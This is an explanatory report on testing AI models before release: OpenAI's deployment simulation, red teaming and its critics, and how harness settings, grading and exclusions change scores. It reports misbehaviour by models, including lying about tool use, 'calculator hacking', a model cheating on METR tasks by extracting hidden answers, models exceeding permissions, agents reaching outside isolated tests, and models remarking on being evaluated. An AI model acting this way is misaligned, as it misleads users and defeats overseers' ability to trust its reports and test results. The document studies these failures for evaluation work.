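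The argument for adversarial search is that the worst failures are often too rare for random sampling to find. Suppose one customer in a million mentions a certain heart medicine together with kidney disease, and the new version always responds by recommending an overdose. A test of 100,000 ordinary questions has less than a 10% chance of including that combination. A pharmacist who knows that kidney disease lowers the safe dose of many medicines might try it in the first hour. In simulation, random testing needed about 3,000 times as many attempts as guided search to make a humanoid fall. Failures that are rare in ordinary use also matter because someone could look for them on purpose.

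The argument for *representative sampling*, which means testing on inputs drawn in the proportions expected in real use, is that a search finds only the kinds of failure its designers had in mind, because they choose the threat model, write the instructions and tell the grader what to flag. Suppose the new version falsely claims to have checked the stock database in one answer in 500. A team looking for overdoses may never notice, but 3,000 ordinary questions have a 99.8% chance of producing at least one such answer. Someone still has to spot it, but nobody has to guess which question will cause it. The sample also gives an estimate of how often the failure occurs in real use, which the success rate of a search does not.

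### How OpenAI simulates a release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the two approaches on OpenAI's own models. Their method, deployment simulation, replays old conversations with a new model:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, after software has removed identifying details. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
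2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit reads the new replies and looks for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind on the list, a model grader with fixed instructions flags the replies that show it. The flagged share is the forecast.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

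The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 in their "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. They made these forecasts before seeing the outcomes, but their forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

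The rates exclude business accounts, software that calls OpenAI's models directly, the coding product Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary for general readers, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows eight of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, in flagged replies per 100,000.

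| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
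| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, but it missed a similar rise in calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as though it had run a search.

Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts from deployment simulation with results from OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led its models to misbehave. OpenAI uses this set in release decisions and in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. The set covers nine kinds of disallowed content, so three successive releases give 27 comparisons between an old model and a new one. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%), which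 is close to chance.

Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremist content. No model failed on any of those prompts, so the test predicted no change each time, while the real rate rose, fell and rose again. The real rate never exceeded 4.6 per 100,000 replies, so some of the movement may be noise. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, including those with small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Both gaps are smaller than the one between 92% and 54%.

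The simulation had more difficulty beating a forecast that rates would not change. For GPT-5.4, it came closer to the real rate than GPT-5.2's rate did for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Fabricated facts and calculator hacking counted heavily against the simulation, lying about tools counted heavily in its favour, and the other 17 behaviours nearly cancelled out. The simulation did better for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, so even a small error in the simulation could make its forecast worse than assuming no change. However, a developer can't know in advance which rates will stay the same, and large changes matter most for a decision to release.

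The researchers registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two errors, and each correction made their method look worse. They tested whether the simulation's rates beat those estimated from Challenging Prompts. The p-value (the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the methods were equally good) was 0.13 for the March forecasts, 0.006 for the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not show a clear advantage, and the researchers say that readers should not treat the final figure as confirmation.

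A further reason for caution is that Williams and colleagues work at OpenAI and assessed their own company's models on conversations that outsiders cannot see. The graders were also OpenAI models. Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can also hide the graders' mistakes. If a grader wrongly flagged one good reply in 10,000, it would add 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the rate measured after release. That is more than the total measured rate of some of these behaviours, and the two figures would agree partly because they shared the error.

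### What happened with calculator hacking

The forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, the largest error for GPT-5.4. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were then the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the large errors. If it had been perfect, the largest error for any behaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the simulation was off because they generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT users, and they have since changed this. If they are right, the error is an engineering fault and is weak evidence about whether old conversations can predict new ones.

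Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that sampling finds failures nobody had thought of. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a red team would have had little reason to look for it. The researchers later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and found the behaviour, so the audit would have revealed it before the real release. This is one retrospective success with a fairly frequent behaviour, and the researchers call it limited evidence.

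They also estimated how common a new kind of misbehaviour could be without their audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations detecting it. They assumed that the audit would detect any kind that occurred at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. A behaviour with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only about one in 200 such samples. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours, so the chance of missing any that were this common is at most 5%. The audit found no new behaviours. The weak point is the assumption about what the audit would detect, which a single retrospective detection cannot establish.

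### Whether the model could tell

Replayed conversations are harder to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9% to 100% of transcripts in each group of traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Some real conversations looked like tests because users were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

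The researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for remarks about how its overseers would judge it. Such remarks appeared in 62% to 76% of runs in tests of its honesty and loyalty, and in 0.12% of real conversations.

The evaluations in this comparison included coding benchmarks and examination questions, which are easy to spot by their format, but did not include Challenging Prompts. Those prompts come from real conversations, so they probably look real to the model, and it is unlikely that they predicted so poorly because the model recognized them as tests. The way they were selected is a more likely cause.

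Evaluators can also make adversarial tests more realistic. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) compares Anthropic's auditing tool Petri with a modified version, using both to re-create the same harmless task from real use. The model under test consistently judged the modified version more realistic. In some settings, though, it still seldom judged the modified version's transcript more realistic than that of the real conversation.

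### Agents, and evaluators outside the company

Simulating a release is harder when the model uses tools, because its replies may depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

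The invented responses were poor until the researchers gave the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. They showed a judge model a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without these aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so a judge that looked for other clues might do better.

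Outside evaluators have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection recorded in 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of cases, while guessing would be right in 50%. WildChat is useful for rough comparisons, but the researchers tested it only on OpenAI's models, and its conversations came from older OpenAI models.

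### What replayed conversations cannot reach

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, even the 700,000 conversations from the GPT-5.4 period would contain only three or four cases. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards, as the estimation methods for rare failures do, but this helps only if someone knows which conversations are risky.

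Old conversations also cannot contain requests that users will make only once the new model can do more. The simulation replaces a single reply, so it cannot show how a user would respond to the new one. The researchers saw no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but that was a preliminary experiment on chats, and a model that works alone for hours has more opportunities to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited, monitored internal use revealed failures that existing tests had missed, which the company then turned into new tests.

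The study also leaves open which failures a red team would have found in GPT-5.4 that the simulation missed. Challenging Prompts are a fixed set of old adversarial prompts, and nobody searched for failures in GPT-5.4 itself. The results show that the set was a poor guide to how often misbehaviour would occur. To answer the open question, researchers would have to test the same model with both methods, using the same budget and grader, and list the distinct failures each one found.

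### The objection that red teaming gives no assurance

CSET (2025), summarising a workshop on AI testing, argues that red teaming is only an indicator, though people treat it as a guarantee. A red team can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are no others, and it doesn't measure how much risk remains. The developer's predictions about harm shape the choice of testers and scenarios, so the test may miss dangers the developer didn't foresee.

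Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, reached a harsher conclusion after studying six exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and Claude 2. They accept that companies can use red teaming well in private, but say that presenting it as the answer to every risk comes close to "security theater". The US executive order on AI safety then in force mentioned red teaming eight times, but its definition did not specify which risks testers should look for, who should take part or whether the practice was enough on its own. Crowdsourced testers with little time kept returning to subjects where harmful answers were easy to get, so harder subjects may have gone untested. Majumdar and colleagues add that current practice concentrates on flaws in the model and neglects the wider system around it.

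*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes work at Microsoft, partly answers the complaint about scope. It presents red teaming as an attempt to imitate real attacks on complete products, which goes beyond safety benchmarks that test only the model. It also acknowledges that some scepticism about current methods is healthy.

Kaur replies to the complaint about assurance by calculating how strongly each test outcome favours one of two models over the other. In the hypothetical example, one model fails twice as often as the other, and the test has 520 independent prompts. The table gives the figure for each outcome.

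| Failure rates compared | No failures in 520 tests | One failure in 520 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | favours the safer model 13.7 to 1 | favours the safer model 6.8 to 1 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | favours the safer model 1.3 to 1 | favours the riskier model 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | favours the safer model 1.03 to 1 | favours the riskier model 1.95 to 1 |

Kaur concludes that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the higher rate is above about 0.13%, and weaker evidence below it. In the top row, even one failure counts in the model's favour, because a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 tests. A modest number of tests can therefore give real assurance about common failures.

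For rare failures, the objection also applies to ordinary testing, since neither method can rule out a failure that happens once in ten million uses. Unlike red teaming, though, sampling gives an upper limit on the failure rate for the population it samples. To make red-team results more informative, CSET suggests attacking a version of the model without safeguards alongside the protected one. If the same team easily breaks the unprotected model but can't break the protected one, that is evidence that the team was competent and that the safeguards work. CSET also suggests testing a product with a small group of users first, so that red-teamers can learn how people use it.

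### The objection that adversarial tests distort comparisons

Suppose the pharmacy collects 500 questions that led its current assistant to recommend an overdose, and that each of them does so in 10% of answers. If the pharmacy asks the same assistant all 500 questions again, about 50 of the answers will recommend an overdose. The assistant will seem to have improved by 90%, although it hasn't changed, because each question was collected after a single unlucky answer.

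A comparison with a different assistant can be just as misleading. Another company's assistant might be equally dangerous overall but make mistakes about different medicines. It would do well on the 500 questions because none of them came from its own failures. This could partly explain why Challenging Prompts, which OpenAI collected from earlier models' failures, predicted so few of the changes in newer models.

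According to Kaur's summary, *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a position paper by Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues, argues that the conditions for validly comparing attack success rates are rarely met. One reason is that the success rate depends on how the outputs are graded. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming and applies eight ways of judging harm to the same model outputs. Changing the judge and the score at which an answer counts as harmful changed the success rate, and in one comparison reversed which model looked more robust. The experiment used English prompts from one benchmark and two open models, so it shows that a reversal can happen but not how often.

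Defenders of adversarial test sets can argue that they require fewer prompts. By Kaur's calculation, detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% reliability takes about 3,700 prompts for each model. The same formula gives about 370,000 for a drop from 0.01% to 0.005%. On an adversarial set where one model fails 40% of the time and the other 20%, about 60 prompts each would be enough. Such a set can show with few prompts whether a repair worked on known weaknesses, provided that the pharmacy first measures the old version's failure rate on it with fresh answers.

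The disagreement is therefore about whether results on the hard questions carry over to real use. If halving the failures on those questions also halves them in use, a small test is an efficient way to measure improvement. OpenAI's data give little reason to assume that it does. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, for instance, the failure rate on Challenging Prompts about violent crime rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell by nearly half. A developer who wants to compare two models fairly can search each one separately with the same search budget, or use sampled conversations if the failures are common enough.

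### Which test suits which failure

Representative sampling is the better way to find failures that are common but unforeseen, such as calculator hacking or faults in the software around a model. According to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), the digital bank Nubank runs simulated conversations with its customer service agents before it releases changes. It found failed tool calls this way, as well as a server that lacked the component for reading the agent's tool commands. Such a fault would presumably affect most conversations that need a tool, so a batch of 100 conversations, which takes Nubank under ten minutes, is plenty to reveal it.

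Search is the better choice when a failure is rare but some signal can guide the search. The signal can be a score, a record of how weaker versions failed, or an expert's suspicion, like that of the pharmacist who tests questions about heart medicines and kidney disease. Once the search finds a failure, importance sampling can estimate how often a given question leads to it. The developer still needs ordinary conversations to learn how often customers ask that question.

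Some failures are rare and give no signal to guide a search. The pharmacy's assistant might recommend an overdose once in 10 million conversations, for no reason that anyone can connect with the medicine, the customer or the wording. The doses in all its other answers could be correct, so a search would have no smaller errors to follow. A sample of a million conversations would probably contain no overdose. A limited release would not help much either. If the assistant holds five million conversations a day and the pharmacy starts with 1% of them, the first overdose will take 200 days on average to appear, compared with two days after a full release.

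The pharmacy can still reduce the harm without finding the failure. A simple program could compare every dose in the assistant's answers with the leaflet and block any answer that gives more than the maximum. The pharmacy does not need to know which question causes the error, and it can test the program directly on thousands of answers with wrong doses.

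## What a test report has to record

Whichever mix of tests the pharmacy chooses, the people who rely on the result will see a few numbers in a report. They cannot interpret those numbers without the test conditions, because changing one condition can alter a result as much as changing the model. Two evaluations from 2026 show how large the effect can be.

### Two scores for one model on the same day

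ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. A model gets no instructions, so it has to explore each game to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number a typical person needs. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on 3 September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% in one scaffold and 99.9% in another on the same unpublished games.

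ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface. A model can carry notes from move to move, but it has to choose what to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features the model's developer built for long tasks. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it grows too long.

The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts. The 62.7% is from the highest setting, "max", and the 99.9% is from "high", two steps lower.

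| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the reasoning setting held fixed, changing the harness shifts the score by 36 points at max and 45 points at high. The reasoning setting matters a great deal in the Standard harness, where Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little, but hardly at all in the other harness.

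OpenAI had already found a similar gap with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old moves instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model with its own settings, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra are consistent with this finding.

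OpenAI concludes that people who compare models should use the settings its customers get. ARC Prize argues that a shared, minimal interface allows a consistent comparison between companies, and that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Both arguments are reasonable, since the Standard score is the better basis for ranking models from several companies and the Provider Adapter score is closer to what an OpenAI customer would experience. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels each one.

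Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, though only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol's score.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts, measured in human working time. The estimates use the same data and differ only in how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

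| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated in the same scaffold. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can affect how often a model cheats.

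The estimates are so far apart because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve in which the chance of success, p, falls as the human working time, t, grows:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

The time horizon is the t at which p is 50%, which is 2 to the power α/β. If the curve is shallow, a modest change in the success rate changes the time horizon a lot. With β = 0.5, a rise in the success rate from 50% to 73% on tasks of a given length quadruples it. Long tasks determine a strong model's time horizon, and The Decoder reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Reclassifying a few attempts on those tasks can therefore change the estimate greatly, and excluding those attempts left METR with no data for several of the tasks.

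None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its skill. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving it out assumes that the remaining tasks are representative of the ones left out. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

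The three figures come from version 1.1 of METR's task suite, introduced in January 2026. METR re-estimated the horizons of many earlier models on that version, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. It revised its measurements again in November, in a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Time horizons from the new suite are not directly comparable with the June figures, so a report needs to name the version of the test as well as the version of the model.

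Time horizons need careful interpretation because equal ratios of human time may not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. An improvement from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

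### The fields of a record

Someone who wants to repeat a test, compare it with another or apply it to a product needs at least the information in this table. Published checklists include many of the same items.

| Field | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | Developers change the model behind a product's name, and an old result may not hold for the new one. |
| System prompt | The standing instructions can cause a failure or prevent one. |
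| Safeguards on or off | Customers use the protected version, but a thief with a stolen model could remove the protection. |
| Scaffold and tools | At the same reasoning setting, Astra's score changed by 36 points or more between two scaffolds. |
| Network access | A model with internet access may look up the answers or affect systems outside the test. |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and reasoning effort change what a model writes. |
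| Attempts per item | A best-of-ten score can be much higher than a single-attempt score. |
| Search budget | No failures after an afternoon's search is weaker evidence than none after a month's. |
| Input source | The source determines which uses the result applies to, and whether the model may have seen the inputs in training. |
| Grader and its error rates | When failures are rare, most flags can be false. |
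| Stopping rule | A tester who stops when the result looks good, or bad, biases the estimate. |
| Exclusions | Leaving out cheating attempts raised Sol's estimated time horizon from 11.3 to 71 hours. |
| Uncertainty | No failures in 100 attempts and none in 100,000 both appear as 0%. |

Omitting a field can make a comparison impossible to interpret. For example, OpenAI tested whether models exceed their permissions when facing a difficult or impossible task. Its announcement of Astra reported that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" did so 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. That sentence does not specify whether Astra had safeguards, or how many attempts each model made. Astra's result is consistent with a true rate of up to 14% if it made 20 attempts, but only up to 0.3% if it made 1,000.

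In 2026, AI agents reached external systems from tests that were supposed to be isolated. These incidents showed that evaluators have to verify isolation and report how they did so.

The number of attempts per item can affect rankings as well as precision. Two of the open models that Angell and colleagues tested changed places as the number of answers per request grew. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes over 500 benchmark runs in which 14 models attempted every task five times. Suppose two agents are both 90% accurate, but one always fails on the same 10% of tasks and the other fails on a different 10% in each run. A developer can repair the first agent or keep it away from those tasks, but can't do either with the second because its failures aren't tied to particular tasks. The researchers recommend reporting how much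 the results vary on each task, along with the worst outcomes, and releasing transcripts. By reading transcripts of simulated customer service, they learned that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores did not show.

The stopping rule matters even if the tester is honest. Suppose each attempt fails with probability p, and the tester stops at the first failure, on attempt N, and reports a rate of 1/N. That estimate averages about p × ln(1/p). If p is 1 in 10,000, the average is about nine times too high, because a failure early in the search produces a very high estimate. A tester can avoid this problem by fixing the number of attempts in advance.

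Exclusions are easy to overlook because they often appear in a footnote. According to the notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, it shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run and counts unfinished tasks as incorrect. Each of Astra's runs in the September results cost more than $17,000, so a reader who took the cost rule literally would expect the highest scores to be missing.

A confidence interval can also leave out sources of error. METR treats the average human time for a task as exact, even when only a few people completed it. ErnestScribbler (2026) added the missing uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a blog post based on code written almost entirely by AI, and the intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, but the time it takes for horizons to double changed by less than 10%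 in every variation. A report should therefore say which uncertainties its interval covers, since individual figures can be unreliable even when the trend is reliable.

### The listed items and the population they stand for

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), use "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the listed questions and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy on the wider population of questions. They recommend that evaluators state which one they mean, because the uncertainty differs between the two.

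Suppose the pharmacy asks its assistant 500 dosing questions, ten times each. The assistant always answers 400 of them correctly and gets the other 100 right half the time, so its accuracy is 90%. The score varies for two reasons. The assistant's answers vary on the 100 harder questions, and another set of 500 questions might contain more or fewer hard ones. Let W be the variance within questions, B the variance between questions, n the number of questions and k the number of answers to each:

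standard error for the 500 questions = √(W / (n × k))

standard error for the wider population = √((B + W/k) / n)

Here W is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05, and B is 0.04. The 95% confidence interval is about ±0.6 percentage points for the 500 questions and ±1.9 points for the wider population. Asking each question a thousand times would shrink the first interval almost to nothing, but the second would stay at about ±1.8 points unless the test included more questions.

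Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and found that some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A common shortcut, the standard deviation of the question scores divided by √n, gives an interval that is valid for the larger population of questions but too wide for the fixed benchmark. They also fitted a statistical model that estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. It gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions.

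The same statistical model can distinguish between kinds of inconsistency. In NIST's example, AI models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks. One consisted of questions about small tables of data, and the other involved judging whether logical arguments were valid. The AI models answered any one table question more consistently than any one logic question, but their performance varied more across the table questions.

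None of these calculations can show whether the questions represent the population the reader cares about. If pharmacists wrote the 500 questions, the wider population is questions that pharmacists would write, and customers may ask different ones.

### What adversarial tests need in addition

The testers are part of the conditions of an adversarial test, so a report should describe their expertise, languages, time and access, including whether they could see the model's reasoning or switch off its filters. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement*, an article from the AI Research Center, adds that readers need to know who chose the testers, who paid them and who controlled publication. Without that information, readers may think an "external" evaluation was more independent than it was.

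METR's reports are good examples, although they mostly concern capabilities. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR stated that it had access to the final model, to a version without guardrails and to the model's raw reasoning, and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. Their review did not change METR's conclusions, but METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information, so the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR reported an unpaid agreement, ten business days of access and five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off. METR also stated what it had left out, including any assessment of the model's alignment.

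The record has to include the unsuccessful attempts too. Suppose a tester makes 300 attempts and gets 12 overdose recommendations, then deletes 200 unsuccessful attempts as "warming up". The reported success rate rises from 4% to 12%. Saving only a screenshot of each success is worse, since the screenshot may leave out the model's settings and any earlier messages and retries.

The report should explain how the testers chose their inputs and whether they reused questions that had made an older version of the model fail. Findings from the same template are not independent, so the report should also say how many attempts, separate lines of attack and distinct causes of failure there were. If the testers plan to count failures, they should write down the scoring rule before they see the results.

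Finally, readers need a list of what nobody searched, such as other languages, long conversations, connected tools or uploaded images, because they could easily mistake a blank entry for a clean result. The article from the AI Research Center recommends recording any part of the system that the developer did not disclose as a limitation, rather than assuming how it works.

The article recommends fixing the target, the limits of the testers' authority and the evidence they must keep, and letting testers search however they like within those limits. Some testers object that so many rules make a search predictable. A script that dictated every prompt certainly would, but these rules leave the choice of prompts to the testers. Evaluators can publish the method and the counts while keeping the dangerous prompts in a restricted file, which addresses the concern that a full record could help people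 attack the system.

A report should also separate adversarial results from representative ones. NIST did this in a pilot with separate protocols for model testing, red teaming and field testing. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 51 red-teamers tried to make applications reveal prohibited information in randomly assigned scenarios. NIST stated that the exercise was not designed to imitate real use.

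### A worked record

Suppose the pharmacy tests version 4.2 of its assistant in two ways before releasing it. In the automated search, another model writes 40,000 questions intended to make version 4.2 recommend an overdose. In the representative test, the pharmacy draws 5,000 past customer conversations at random and has version 4.2 write the last reply in each.

| | Automated search | Representative conversations |
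|---|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2 with its usual instructions and stock database, dose filter off | The same |
| Network access | None, after the pharmacy checked that outside connections failed | The same |
| Attempts per item | One | One |
| Input source | Questions from a model with 800 written scenarios | Customer conversations from June |
| Grader | A model, with two pharmacists reading every flag | The same |
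| Grader's detection rate | 180 of 200 known overdoses | The same |
| Flags | 46 | 7 |
| Confirmed failures | 3 | 0 |
| Stopping rule | 40,000 attempts, fixed in advance | 5,000 conversations, fixed in advance |
| Exclusions | None | 150 conversations that included photographs |
| Not searched | Languages other than English, conversations of several messages | Other months |

Two of the three failures came from reading pounds as kilograms, and one came from counting an ingredient twice. The pharmacy asked each of the three questions another 100 times. The two questions about weight produced 11 and 9 more failures, and the question about the ingredient produced none.

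The record supports these statements:

- "With its dose filter off, version 4.2 can recommend an overdose. It did so in 3 of 40,000 automated attempts, from two known causes."
- "We found no overdose in 5,000 randomly chosen customer conversations from June. Allowing for the overdoses that our grader misses, we are 95% confident that the rate in conversations like these is below about 0.07%."
- "We did not test photographs or languages other than English."

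The 0.07% is the rule-of-three limit for 5,000 conversations (0.06%) divided by the grader's 90% detection rate. It would be too low if the overdoses customers encounter are harder to detect than the 200 known ones.

The record does not support the following statements:

- "The assistant recommends an overdose about once in 13,000 conversations." That is the success rate of the automated search, and customers ask different questions.
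- "The assistant fails in 3 of 45,000 cases." Adding the two tests together gives a rate for a mixture of questions that nobody will ever ask in those proportions.
- "Customers are safer than the search suggests, because the search was trying to cause failures." If customers' conversations had the same 1 in 13,000 rate, a sample of 5,000 would still contain no overdose about 69% of the time. Customers could even have a higher rate, if they often ask about something the search never tried.
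- "We have found the causes of overdose." Of the three failures, one is the only example of its kind, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure has a new cause is one in three. With so few failures, even that is only a rough guess.
- "Version 4.2 is safer than version 4.1, which failed 9 times in the same search." If the two versions were equally likely to fail, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur about 15% of the time.
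- "Customers will receive overdose recommendations at this rate." The dose filter was off, so the record does not describe the product with the filter on.

The pharmacy's estimate of the search's success rate depends on the stopping rule in the record. If the pharmacy had searched until the third failure and found it on attempt 40,000, instead of fixing 40,000 attempts in advance, the unbiased estimate would be 2 in 39,999, about a third lower than 3 in 40,000.

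The pharmacy can learn more about customers by counting how often they ask the kinds of question the assistant failed on. Suppose it searches 100,000 past questions and finds 40 in which a parent gives a child's weight in pounds and asks about the syrup. If the assistant fails on 10% of them, this cause alone would produce about 4 overdoses per 100,000 questions, or 0.004%. The sample of 5,000 would probably have contained none of these overdoses. The pharmacy should run the assistant on the 40 real questions to check the 10%, because parents will have worded them differently from the test questions.

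## Reporting standards and how published reports measure up

AI developers have mostly decided for themselves what to put in their *model reports*, which include system cards and model cards. Several groups have recently published standards for such reports, but most of these standards leave out red teaming.

### How STREAM scores a report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the first version of a voluntary standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Its eight authors include researchers from METR, Stanford University, the policy institute GovAI and SecureBio, which builds biology tests for AI models. They revised it after comments from 23 outside experts, some of them at AI companies.

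STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- *Threat relevance* (3 criteria): the danger the test is about, the scores that would rule it in or out, and an example question.
- *Test construction, grading and scoring* (9): the number and format of the questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or a model graded the answers.
- *Model elicitation* (3): the model version, the active safeguards, and the prompts, tools and budgets.
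- *Model performance* (3): the scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions.
- *Baseline performance* (5): how well human experts did, or why there is no such comparison.
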